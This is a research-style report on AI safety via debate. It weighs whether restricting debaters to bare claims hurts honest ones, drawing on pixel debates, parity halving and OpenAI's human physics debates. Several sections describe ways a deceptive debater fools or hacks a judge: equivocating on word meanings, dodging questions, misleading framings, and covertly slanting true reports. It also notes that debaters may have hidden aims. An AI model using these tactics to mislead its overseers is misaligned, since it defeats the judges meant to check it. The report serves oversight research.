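# What Honest AI Debaters Lose When Analogies, Explanation and Narrative Are Banned

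## The proposal to restrict debaters, and the argument that it hurts the truthful side

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisors cannot answer themselves. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The debater who defended that answer earns a reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* to address a weakness in the usual one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, which breaks down when the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A person may be unable to find a subtle flaw in a long proof but able to see it once somebody points it out, and debate rewards a second system for pointing it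 out.

A clever speaker can mislead a judge who needs help with a question. One response is to limit what the debaters may say. The strictest limit would allow only claims that can be true or false and evidence the judge can check, such as quotations or data. It would ban explanations, analogies and stories, even when they make the claims and evidence easier to grasp. But a truthful debater uses these too, and may need them more than a deceptive one does.

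### How a debate works

In the basic game, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of dispute, and the judge has to settle only its last step, without hearing every consideration for and against the two places.

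The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since an opponent will expose anything else. They support this hope with a result from complexity theory. A judge that can run only quick checks can, with one adviser, handle problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With two perfect opponents, it can handle a class that theorists believe is far larger, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistake about the small question left at the end of the debate. Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether human judges come close enough to that.

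*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) has since made the assumption formal. It sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training to keep an AI research assistant from sabotaging its employer's work. One condition is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Any rule about what debaters may say makes that condition easier or harder to meet.

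In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Below, the honest debater is the one arguing for the correct answer and the deceptive debater is the one arguing for a wrong answer, whatever either believes. This is a simplification, because lying also requires believing that the claim is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* criticizes experiments with assigned answers for leaving that out.

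To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used a condition called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. The judge may question the adviser but hears nobody else. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with one untrusted expert facing one person who cannot check what the expert says. Their debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the correct answer on 84% of questions with debate and 74% with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the same comparison with AI models as the experts. Judges became more accurate when the debaters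 were selected to be more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

Later results are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. Weaker AI judges saw no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes did worse after reading the debate. Even after debate, people were wrong about two times in five, so their judgments would be a noisy training signal.

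### Why anyone would restrict the debaters

Training rewards debaters for winning, so it strengthens any device that reliably impresses the judge, whether or not the device has anything to do with being right. Researchers call this judge hacking. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable to judge hacking whenever the judge errs systematically, because debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a related failure in models that train on their own verdicts. With no reference answer to compare against, the verdict on an answer does not track whether the answer is correct.

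Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate training, expects the problem to be worst where answers are hard to verify, and fears that models there will become compelling faster than they become accurate. The group produced this effect in a small experiment by generating many candidate solutions to ten programming questions and keeping those that a weak AI judge liked best. The judge's approval rose while the share of correct solutions fell. Adding a critic that attacked each solution before the judge ruled removed the effect, so debate is a partial remedy. Ten questions is a small sample, though, and selecting among existing answers applies less pressure than a full training run.

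Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did run full training, at Google DeepMind, for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model as the rater). They think training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. They used word limits, but report that these sometimes kept the critic from saying enough, or from saying it with enough nuance and clarity.

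Irving and colleagues already restricted debaters to short statements in their 2018 proposal. They guessed that no single short sentence could manipulate a person into doing something dangerous. An attack would then need several statements, which would give the opponent time to point it out.

Such restricted formats differ in what they remove, and a single argument written three ways shows how. Suppose the question is how likely a person is to have a rare disease after testing positive for it. The correct answer is about 2%. The deceptive debater defends 95%. An honest debater limited to bare claims and evidence might write:

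> One person in 1,000 has the disease. The test catches every case. It also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2%.

With an explanation, which says how the evidence bears on the answer:

> If 1,000 people are tested, the one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who are well. So one of the about 51 people who test positive is ill, or about 2%.

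With an analogy, which maps the unfamiliar case onto something the judge already understands:

> If a smoke alarm never misses a fire but also goes off over burnt toast one morning in twenty, you check the toaster first when it sounds.

A judge trained in probability needs only the bare version. Many other judges will take a 5% false positive rate to mean that the test is 95% reliable, and the deceptive debater can win them over by citing only that figure. The analogy makes 2% feel less absurd, although nobody could calculate 2% from it. Explanation is hard to ban directly because every sentence in it is also a claim that can be true or false, so designers use proxies such as a word limit or a requirement that debaters offer only quotations.

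### The argument that a ban costs the honest side more

The argument against restricting debaters concerns hard questions, the kind people want debate for. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. On a hard question the judge lacks some of the concepts on which the correct answer depends.
2. When the correct answer is also counterintuitive, the honest debater has to translate it into terms the judge already has. Explanation, analogy and narrative (an account that orders facts into a connected story of causes and effects) are the means of doing so.
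3. A wrong answer often matches what the judge already believes, so the deceptive debater has less to translate.
4. A ban on explanation, analogy and narrative therefore takes more from the honest debater than from the deceptive one.

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute without understanding its concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. The debaters narrow it down to one inference about "free functors", a concept from the branch of algebra called category theory. Both agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one such forgetful functor, and that a functor has only one left adjoint. But one debater denies that the free functor is unique. Its uniqueness follows from the form of the agreed statements, so bare claims are enough for a judge who knows none of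 these terms to see that this debater is wrong.

Irving and colleagues doubt that this carries over to most reasoning, and they seem right, since people constantly work with concepts they cannot formalise. When an argument depends on a way of reasoning that is new to the judge, such as the proper handling of probabilities, the debater must first convince the judge that the method is sound. Irving and colleagues allow that this might be impossible. The disease example shows the problem on a small scale, since the bare statements in its first version don't include the step of counting the healthy people who test positive.

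Sometimes the honest debater cannot put its reason into words. *Debate update*, a post on obfuscated arguments, gives an example. An obfuscated argument is long and flawed, and neither debater can find the faulty step. When the opponent claims that a sound argument has errors hidden somewhere, the honest debater may know that the opponent could find such errors if they existed. But it may know this only through an intuition formed on many examples, which it cannot pass on to the judge. An analogy is perhaps the nearest substitute for seeing those examples, and a ban would remove it.

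The premise about prior belief draws on what psychologists call belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. Irving and colleagues note that if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may have to reply from premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Carro and colleagues found a hint of this among AI judges who deliberated in panels. In panels without much diversity, minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than minority judges with the wrong answer gave up theirs, even when those with the right answer were more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so it may reflect those particular judges more than any general advantage for wrong answers.

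The familiar answer may also be the right one. When the judge already leans towards the truth, the deceptive debater has to do the explaining, so the same reasoning predicts that a ban hurts that side more. The argument is strongest for hard questions with counterintuitive answers. An experiment with few such questions could find no harm from a ban even if the ban does harm on those questions.

### The argument that a ban costs the deceptive side more

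Defenders of restriction argue that these devices give a deceptive debater more freedom than an honest one. An honest debater can use only analogies that fit the facts, while a deceptive debater can try any analogy and keep whichever works best on the judge. In the disease example, the deceptive debater might say that nobody would disbelieve a witness who is right 95 times in 100. The comparison sounds fair but omits the deciding fact, that the disease is rare. A more capable debater can search through more analogies, and training does this search even if nobody intends it.

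An honest debater can expose a bad analogy, but doing so uses up words and the judge's attention, and it requires an explanation that the judge has to follow. Irving and colleagues also worry about a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent may show that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge may be tempted to go on believing the convincing one. If that is common, it is safer to keep emotionally convincing points out of the debate than to rebut them.

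Facts constrain the honest side less than this reasoning suggests. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a debater who says only correct things still decides which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater can slant each report slightly, keep its chance of winning, and over many rounds convey a good deal about a matter the debate was never meant to settle. They worry that a debater whose answer is right may have hidden aims, which is a different danger from a wrong verdict. But both sides have this freedom, and a rule that allows only bare claims leaves it mostly intact. The rule can stop a deceptive debater from inventing a misleading comparison, but the debater can still mention the 5% and leave out the one in 1,000 without saying anything false.

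### Telling whose loss it was

A simple model makes the disagreement exact. It is this report's own illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let h be the persuasive strength of the honest debater and d that of the deceptive debater. The chance that the judge picks the truth is

1 / (1 + e^−(h − d))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two strengths, and with no gap the judge is right half the time. With h = 2.0 and d = 1.2, the judge picks the truth 69% of the time. Opponents of restriction expect a ban to lower h more than d. If it lowers h by 1.0 and d by 0.5, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3 and accuracy falls to 57%. Defenders expect the reverse. If the ban lowers h by 0.5 and d by 1.0, the gap grows to 1.3 and accuracy rises to 79%. If both fall by the same amount, accuracy stays at 69%.

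Khan and colleagues applied a formula of the same form to real debates. They gave each AI model two ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing incorrect ones, on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of 0.8 in the model above equals about 139 Elo points. Models rated higher when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage for the honest side grew as models became more persuasive overall. Debaters had 150 words per argument and could show the judge verified quotations, so the result may not hold under tighter or looser rules.

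Suppose an experimenter runs the same questions under free and restricted rules, and accuracy drops from 69% to 57%. This shows that the gap in persuasiveness between the two sides narrowed by about 0.5 in log-odds, but not how much each side lost or gained. The honest debater might have lost 1.0 and the deceptive debater 0.5, or the honest debater might have lost 0.5 and the deceptive debater nothing. The honest debater might also have lost nothing while the deceptive debater gained 0.5, because short statements without explanation suit a bluffer. Unchanged accuracy is just as ambiguous, since both sides might have lost a great deal or nothing.

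To find out who paid, the experimenter has to restrict one debater at a time. With the strengths from the first scenario, four kinds of debate would come out like this:

| Who is under the ban | h | d | Judge picks the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 2.0 | 1.2 | 69% |
| Only the honest debater | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |
| Only the deceptive debater | 2.0 | 0.7 | 79% |
| Both debaters | 1.0 | 0.7 | 57% |

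The 45% and 79% figures give information that the simple comparison lacks. Experimenters have already used designs of this kind for related purposes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one debater's speeches about a detective story and left the other's unchanged. Arcadia Alignment varied the pressure on the proposer and on the critic separately.

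When only one debater is restricted to bare claims, the judge may find that debater evasive next to a fluent opponent, and the loss from the ban will then look larger than it would if both were restricted. Debates with both sides under the ban can test for this. In the model, the separate effects on the gap, a fall of 1.0 and a rise of 0.5, add up to the joint effect, a fall of 0.5. If real results do not add up in this way, the judge is reacting to the contrast between the debaters, and a single strength for each side cannot describe the debate.

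The model also assumes that the debaters stay fixed, but training changes them. If free debate lets the deceptive side discover judge hacks, d will rise during training. A ban that initially lowers accuracy from 69% to 57% could then still leave the judge better off later, if it keeps d from rising and the honest debater learns to argue well within the rules.

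## Debates that reveal only evidence: pixels and single facts

The strictest format lets debaters show evidence but not comment on it. Irving and colleagues ran a debate close to this in 2018, when language models could not yet argue well enough in words. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the few pixels they uncovered.

### Debating a digit with six pixels

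The pictures came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to test image classifiers. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained in advance to name the digit from six pixels picked at random from the pen strokes, with the rest of the picture hidden. It got 59.4% right, compared with about 10% for blind guessing. A second judge, trained on four pixels, got 48.2% right.

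The experimenters then froze the judge and had an honest and a deceptive debater pick the pixels. Each debater announced its digit, and they took turns revealing one stroke pixel at a time until the judge had its six or four. The debater whose digit the judge rated higher won. Debaters could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. Both chose their moves with a search program that tried thousands of continuations against the judge, so the results approximate perfect play. For each picture, the experimenters played out all nine possible lies, and the honest debater had to beat every one.

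The honest debater won on 88.9% of pictures when the debate revealed six pixels and on 85.2% when it revealed four. Irving and colleagues think this is because a picture is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. In one of their examples, the digit is a 5. The deceptive debater traces the curve at the bottom to suggest a 6, and the honest debater responds with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

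The judge didn't need to be told what a pixel in the top right corner means, because it had learned from many labelled examples how each digit tends to look when only a few pixels show. It lacked information about one picture but had every concept it needed to use that information. Irving and colleagues designed the game so that a debater who knows more than the judge stands in for one who thinks better. The result shows that two opponents can pick far better evidence than random selection. It doesn't show how a judge would fare without the concepts, which is the case that critics of a ban worry about.

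Even here, the rules put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The honest debater would naturally reply by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed only inked pixels. Irving and colleagues suspect that this rule explains the pattern. Although it applied equally to both debaters, it hurt the honest one, who needed to show that something was missing.

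Besides revealing pixels, each debater made one claim when it announced its digit. Irving and colleagues also ran a variant without the announcement, in which the deceptive debater won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, no digit announced | Debate, digits announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first two columns of results are the fairer comparison because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. With four pixels, letting the debaters pick them adds 11.5 points, and the announcement adds another 25.5. With six pixels, the two gains are about equal. Some of the gain from the announcement comes from narrowing the judge's choice to two digits. The rest comes from preventing the deceptive debater from switching lies as the pixels are revealed.

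### One fact at a time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalizes the pixel game into a model called feature debate. A feature is an elementary fact about the world, like the value of a single pixel in a picture. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, such as the probability that some claim is true. Both debaters know every feature. They give their answers and then take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds.

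The judge in the model starts with accurate expectations about the world and revises them correctly with each new fact. Its only mistake is to treat the facts as if nobody had selected them. The MNIST judge had a similar weakness, because it trained on random pixels but then faced chosen ones. A debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate, relative to the opponent's answer.

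If the answer depends on no more than N features, the judge is guaranteed to reach the truth, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, there is no such guarantee, and in the worst case the judge ends up as far from the truth as possible.

These debates can go wrong on conjunctions, where many things must all be true. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its cables are sound, and the judge starts by giving each cable an even chance of being sound. Each debater may reveal five facts. The bridge is in fact safe, so the honest debater shows five sound cables, which raises the judge's estimate that the bridge is safe from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32. The deceptive debater reveals five facts about something else and wins. If one cable had been broken, the honest debater could have won by showing just that cable. The format puts whichever side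 must prove that everything is in order at a disadvantage, even when that side is honest.

A deceptive debater can also stall. It reveals that one of the bolts failed an inspection, and the judge loses confidence in the bridge. The honest debater then has to spend a turn revealing that engineers replaced the bolt. Kovařík and Carey show that on some questions, it takes several facts to clear up a single misleading one. If the deceptive debater has enough misleading facts, the honest debater never gets to the main point.

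Evidence-only debate does better when the facts are independent, like different people's answers to a survey. Each fact then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. Each debater presents its strongest facts first, and it makes no difference who starts. The remaining error is the difference between the total weight of the unused facts on one side and on the other.

That difference can still be large. Suppose the judge starts at 50%. Ten small facts favour the true answer, each worth 0.5 in log-odds, and two striking facts favour the wrong one, each worth 1.5. All the evidence adds up to 5 − 3 = 2, which puts the true answer at 88%. But if each debater may reveal only two facts, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, and the judge puts the true answer at 12%. The judge reaches 50% if the limit is six facts each, and 88% only if it is ten. An honest debater whose case rests on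 many small facts needs a way to add them up for the judge, and a format that allows only single facts doesn't provide one.

### Claims that bind the debater who makes them

Kovařík and Carey consider it critical that debaters in real debates, unlike those in their model, can make high-level claims, which sum up many facts at once and which later facts might contradict. Their example is a picture that shows either a dog or a cat, of which the judge may inspect a single pixel. One debater says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other says that it is a collar on an otherwise white cat. These claims commit the debaters to more than the patch, because an ear and a collar imply different things about the surrounding pixels. The second debater might then name a pixel and say that it is white, which it could not be if it belonged to a brown ear. If the first debater says that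 it is brown, the judge can inspect that pixel to see who is wrong.

A debate of this kind ends when one side contradicts its own answer or an earlier statement, or says something specific enough to check. Kovařík and Carey expect this to favour the honest debater, because true statements about a real picture are consistent with each other. Someone describing an imaginary picture has to invent each new detail to fit both the earlier details and whatever the judge may inspect. Kovařík and Carey argue this informally and leave a model of it to future work.

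The pixel game offers some support. Kovařík and Carey propose checking whether a debate is working by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. With four pixels and no announced digit, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With digits announced, it won 83.8% and 86.7% of the time, so committing to a digit removed most of the advantage of moving second.

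Irving and colleagues also tried a game that relied almost entirely on the players' commitments to their claims. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it in ordinary language before a judge who could not see it. Each could reveal one pixel per debate. The honest player might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The deceptive player has to deny this and says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. A player who hears a false claim about a pixel can use the single reveal to expose it, so not using it amounts to conceding the point. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win, and that they usually had to slow down the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance. These were informal games among colleagues, with no count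 of wins.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) went further and gave the judge no pixels at all. The debaters were four AI models that can process images, and the judge was a text-only model that worked from their descriptions of the picture and two rounds of argument. On questions where two debaters disagreed, the models alone were right 30.7% to 55.0% of the time, depending on the model. After debate the judge was right about 59% to 60% of the time, and it did somewhat worse when it heard a single adviser. So words about a picture can help a judge who cannot check them. But each debater defended its own answer, and none was assigned to deceive. The judge was also a larger model trained for reasoning, and may have worked out some answers from the descriptions alone.

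A debater's commitments expose a lie only if the judge notices the contradiction. In the cat game, for example, the judge has to know what grass looks like. Cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, makes contradictions easier to produce, but the judge still has to recognise them.

### Ten bits

The smallest example of what claims add is a parity question, which Kovařík and Carey use as one of their hard cases. The judge must decide whether ten bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, contain an odd or even number of 1s. Both debaters can see all the bits. After seeing nine of them, the judge is still at 50%, because the tenth is as likely to make the total odd as even. The deceptive debater can always hold back one bit, so the honest debater needs enough turns to show all ten alone.

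Now suppose the debaters can also make claims about the parity of a block of bits. The bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 contain six 1s, so the true answer is even, and the deceptive debater says odd. The honest debater asks the deceptive debater for the parity of each half. Two true replies would add up to even and contradict the deceptive debater's answer, so at least one must be false. The honest debater picks a false one and asks about the halves of that block.

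| Split | Block in dispute | True parities of its parts | The deceptive debater's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1–10 | 1–5 odd, 6–10 odd | 1–5 odd, 6–10 even |
| 2 | Bits 6–10 | 6–8 odd, 9–10 even | 6–8 even, 9–10 even |
| 3 | Bits 6–8 | 6–7 odd, 8 even | 6–7 even, 8 even |
| 4 | Bits 6–7 | 6 even, 7 odd | 6 even, 7 even |

After four splits the dispute is about bit 7. The deceptive debater says it is 0, but the judge checks and finds that it is 1. Ten bits never need more than four splits, whatever the deceptive debater says, because the disputed block shrinks from 10 bits to at most 5, then 3, then 2, then 1. The judge is now certain of the answer after inspecting one bit, whereas with evidence alone it could only guess even after seeing nine.

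The saving grows with the size of the problem. A million bits need only 20 splits. Much more generally, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for every problem debate can decide with debates and judging of manageable length, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In their construction, one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. They also show that no debate can use substantially fewer checks for a quantity like parity, which depends on every bit of the input.

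Irving and colleagues had used the same halving in 2018 for a question about prime numbers. One debater states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many there are up to half of it. If the total is wrong, one of the two ranges must contain an error, and the other debater says which. They repeat this on the disputed range until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

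### What the halving takes for granted

Halving works only if the honest debater knows which half is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the flawed part of an argument can be much harder than writing the argument. In the table above, an honest debater who could not tell which half was false would have to guess at each split and would reach the false bit 1 time in 16, which is worse than picking a bit at random. This problem is closely related to obfuscated arguments.

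Li and colleagues avoid the difficulty by limiting the kinds of argument a debater may offer. Suppose a debater claims that a modelling assumption is sound because most of 99 published papers support it. If it says that 66 do when most actually don't, it must have misreported at least a quarter of those 66, and an opponent who checks a few at random will soon find an error. If it says that exactly 50 do, a single misreported paper would reverse the conclusion, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a debater who offers such a fragile argument loses at once.

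They defend this as natural where each step rests on fuzzy human judgment, and it does leave dishonest debaters fewer places to hide errors. But it also defeats an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain in which every step matters, such as the argument that the bridge with ten cables is safe. Li and colleagues guarantee a win for the honest debater only when a sturdier argument exists.

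The second assumption is that the judge accepts the rule for combining the parts, so the debaters never have to argue for it. In the parity debate, the judge accepts that the parities of two halves determine the parity of the whole. Li and colleagues explicitly require that the rule be simple, that all parties agree on it at the start, and that a person can easily check that it is valid.

Without that knowledge the same ten bits become easy to lie about. Both halves of the sequence really are odd. The deceptive debater can say so truthfully and add that two odd halves make an odd whole. That sounds reasonable to anyone who treats the halves like votes. No amount of checking bits will expose the error, since every statement about the bits is true. The honest debater has to correct the rule:

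> If you pair up the 1s in each half, each half has one left over. Those two make a pair, so none is left over.

A strict format that bans explanation might still let the honest debater say that odd plus odd is even, and the deceptive debater would deny it. Counting a few small cases could still provide the evidence to settle the matter. That is a point in favour of restriction, because people can easily test some rules without understanding them.

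On an unfamiliar subject, the rule for getting from the facts to the answer is often harder to test than the facts. Irving and colleagues say that splitting up a body of evidence works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. Suppose a judge who can see every patient's record has to decide which of two treatments is better. Treatment A cured 36 of 100 patients and treatment B cured 74 of 100. But doctors had given A to 90 severe cases and 10 mild ones, and B to 10 severe and 90 mild. A cured 30% of its severe cases and 90% of its mild ones, while B cured 20% and 80%, so A is the better treatment. The deceptive debater needs only the two totals, which are true and which the judge can verify. The honest debater can show the breakdown too, but somebody still has to tell the judge why a treatment that does better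 in both groups can do worse overall, and which comparison answers the question.

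## Physics debates in 250 characters: OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate on questions whose concepts the judge did not understand. People who knew some physics stood in for capable AI systems as debaters, and people who knew less acted as judges and had to pick the right answer. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a reason to give lazy and wrong answers. The team wanted rules that would reward good answers more.

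The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles that require careful thought about concepts but little calculation. One is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and that the debaters understood well. A question about a slinky caused trouble because videos show what the spring does, but nobody on the team could find a good explanation of why. They also avoided questions that one decisive argument would settle. The questions they chose were therefore close to the hard case that critics of a ban have in mind.

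At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with no other structure. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judges with judges who had read nothing, and with judges who had read a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one. But the workers rushed, so the team brought in better judges who could question the debaters. Even those who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team then stopped looking for small statistical gains and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

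The evidence consists of the team's own observations, with no table of accuracies for any format, and the team changed the rules whenever they saw a failure. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. These observations can show how debates go wrong when people try hard to win them, but not how often.

### How the deceptive debater used free text

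In free-text debates, the honest debater could not make the deceptive one answer a question. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The deceptive debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question to gain time and take over the conversation. Judges found it hard to remember which objections had been answered. Often the two sides didn't narrow down their disagreement and just repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling point. Barnes and colleagues write that the deceptive debater often gained control of the "narrative flow" and steered the debate away from the weak parts of the case.

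In another tactic, the deceptive debater broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. If this case was compelling, the honest debater could end up attacking it instead of presenting their own. Honest debaters seemed to do worse this way than when they presented their own case and the deceptive debater attacked it. A rule that allows only true claims and checkable evidence would not have prevented this tactic.

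Defenders of a ban on explanations and analogies can point to these debates, since the honest debater was as free to explain as the deceptive one and that freedom didn't help enough. But much of the damage came from dodging questions and changing the subject, which the ban would still allow.

### Nested claims, and words with two meanings

The team's next step was to control what the debaters argued about. A round in the new format went like this:

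1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims, and together with the statement they support, these may take up no more than 250 characters, or about 45 words.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be on the safe side, the team let the deceptive debater choose which one.
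5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches a maximum depth, the judge decides who won the last round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. Judges could therefore accept anything both sides agreed on, and could decide a debate solely by catching one debater in a lie.

The 250-character limit made it harder to change the subject, but it also left very little room to define a word. In the team's smallest example, which needs no physics, the deceptive debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but they count 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong, because only 7 lies between 5 and 10. The deceptive debater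 can switch between the two readings, depending on whether the honest debater attacks the counts or the sum.

The general pattern is an argument of the form "X is true, and X implies Y", where X has two readings. On one reading X is true but does not imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. If X has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. But when a concept takes longer to define than the judge has time to read, some ambiguity always remains for the deceptive debater to use.

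The obvious remedy is to make ambiguous debaters lose, but Barnes and colleagues rejected it because the honest debater "will inevitably say ambiguous things too". Both sides have only 250 characters, too few for an honest debater to define an unfamiliar concept. The limit therefore left the honest debater without room to be precise and the judge without a reason to hold vagueness against the other side. Kenton and colleagues later saw the first of these problems when they limited the length of an AI critic's comments.

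The rules also failed to stop the misleading framework. Each round moved to a single claim, so if every claim was true, the honest debater had nothing to challenge. By the end of 2020, the researchers had added a question to each round about which answer that round's claims supported. An honest debater could move the debate to this question and argue that the claims, though true, gave a false impression, which in effect made room for explanation again.

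### The iceberg in bare claims, and in a picture

The iceberg shows what 250 characters can and cannot do. Suppose it floats in a tub that is full to the brim, so that any rise would spill. The right answer is that the level stays the same. An honest debater could put the case in 162 characters:

> The level stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. The bubble's air weighs almost nothing. The ice melts into its own weight of water.

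A deceptive debater, following an argument that came up in the team's debates, could reply:

> The water spills over. Melting lets the air out of the berg. The berg sinks lower. Its displacement increases.

We can see where this goes wrong by working through an iceberg with 900 grams of ice around a 200-millilitre air bubble below the waterline. To float, the berg has to displace 900 grams of water, or 900 millilitres, so 700 millilitres of ice and 200 of air are below the waterline. When the bubble opens, the air escapes and water fills the hollow. The ice still weighs 900 grams, so 900 millilitres of ice must now be under water to displace the same amount. The berg does sink lower, with more ice under water than before, but the water level does not change.

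| What "displacement" covers | Before the air escapes | After | "It increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the berg holds below the waterline | 900 ml | 900 ml | False | Would follow |
| Only the ice below the waterline | 700 ml | 900 ml | True | Does not follow |

The deceptive debater switches between two meanings of "volume", claiming to mean the ice when the honest debater disputes that displacement increases, and everything when the honest debater disputes that the water spills. The researchers offer a sample reply pointing out that the opponent relied on one meaning earlier and is defending another now, but it takes about 220 of the 250 characters and still doesn't mention the air. They report that such replies did not work reliably, and they expected worse results with concepts less familiar than volume.

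The word "weight" in the honest argument is also ambiguous, since it can mean how much matter there is or how hard it presses down. Barnes and colleagues list this among the ambiguities that could decide the debate. If the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, a careful judge may wonder what happens to the little weight it has. In *Icebergs in Baths*, on an online physics forum, neorich argued against the answer in Epstein's book on these grounds, saying that part of the water the iceberg displaces holds up the air, so the level should drop a little when the air floats off. But the air in the bubble weighs the same as an equal volume of the air outside, which buoys it up. The objection would hold only if the air in the bubble were compressed.

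The same case also fits into a familiar picture. Epstein's book asks the reader to move the bubble to the top of the berg and pop it. The physics teacher Walorski, in *If you had an iceberg in a bathtub and it melted*, answers the question for plain ice by imagining the hole that the ice would leave in the water. Together they give something like this:

> If the bubble moved up through the ice until it was just a dent in the top, the berg's weight wouldn't change, so the water level wouldn't either. If you then lifted the berg out and the hole it left in the water stayed open, the water needed to fill that hole would weigh as much as the berg. The melted berg would therefore fill the hole exactly.

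This explanation takes 323 characters, so it would have been too long for one argument. It avoids the word "displacement", so the deceptive debater can't switch to another meaning of the word. The judge can also see why the level stays the same without first learning the principle of flotation.

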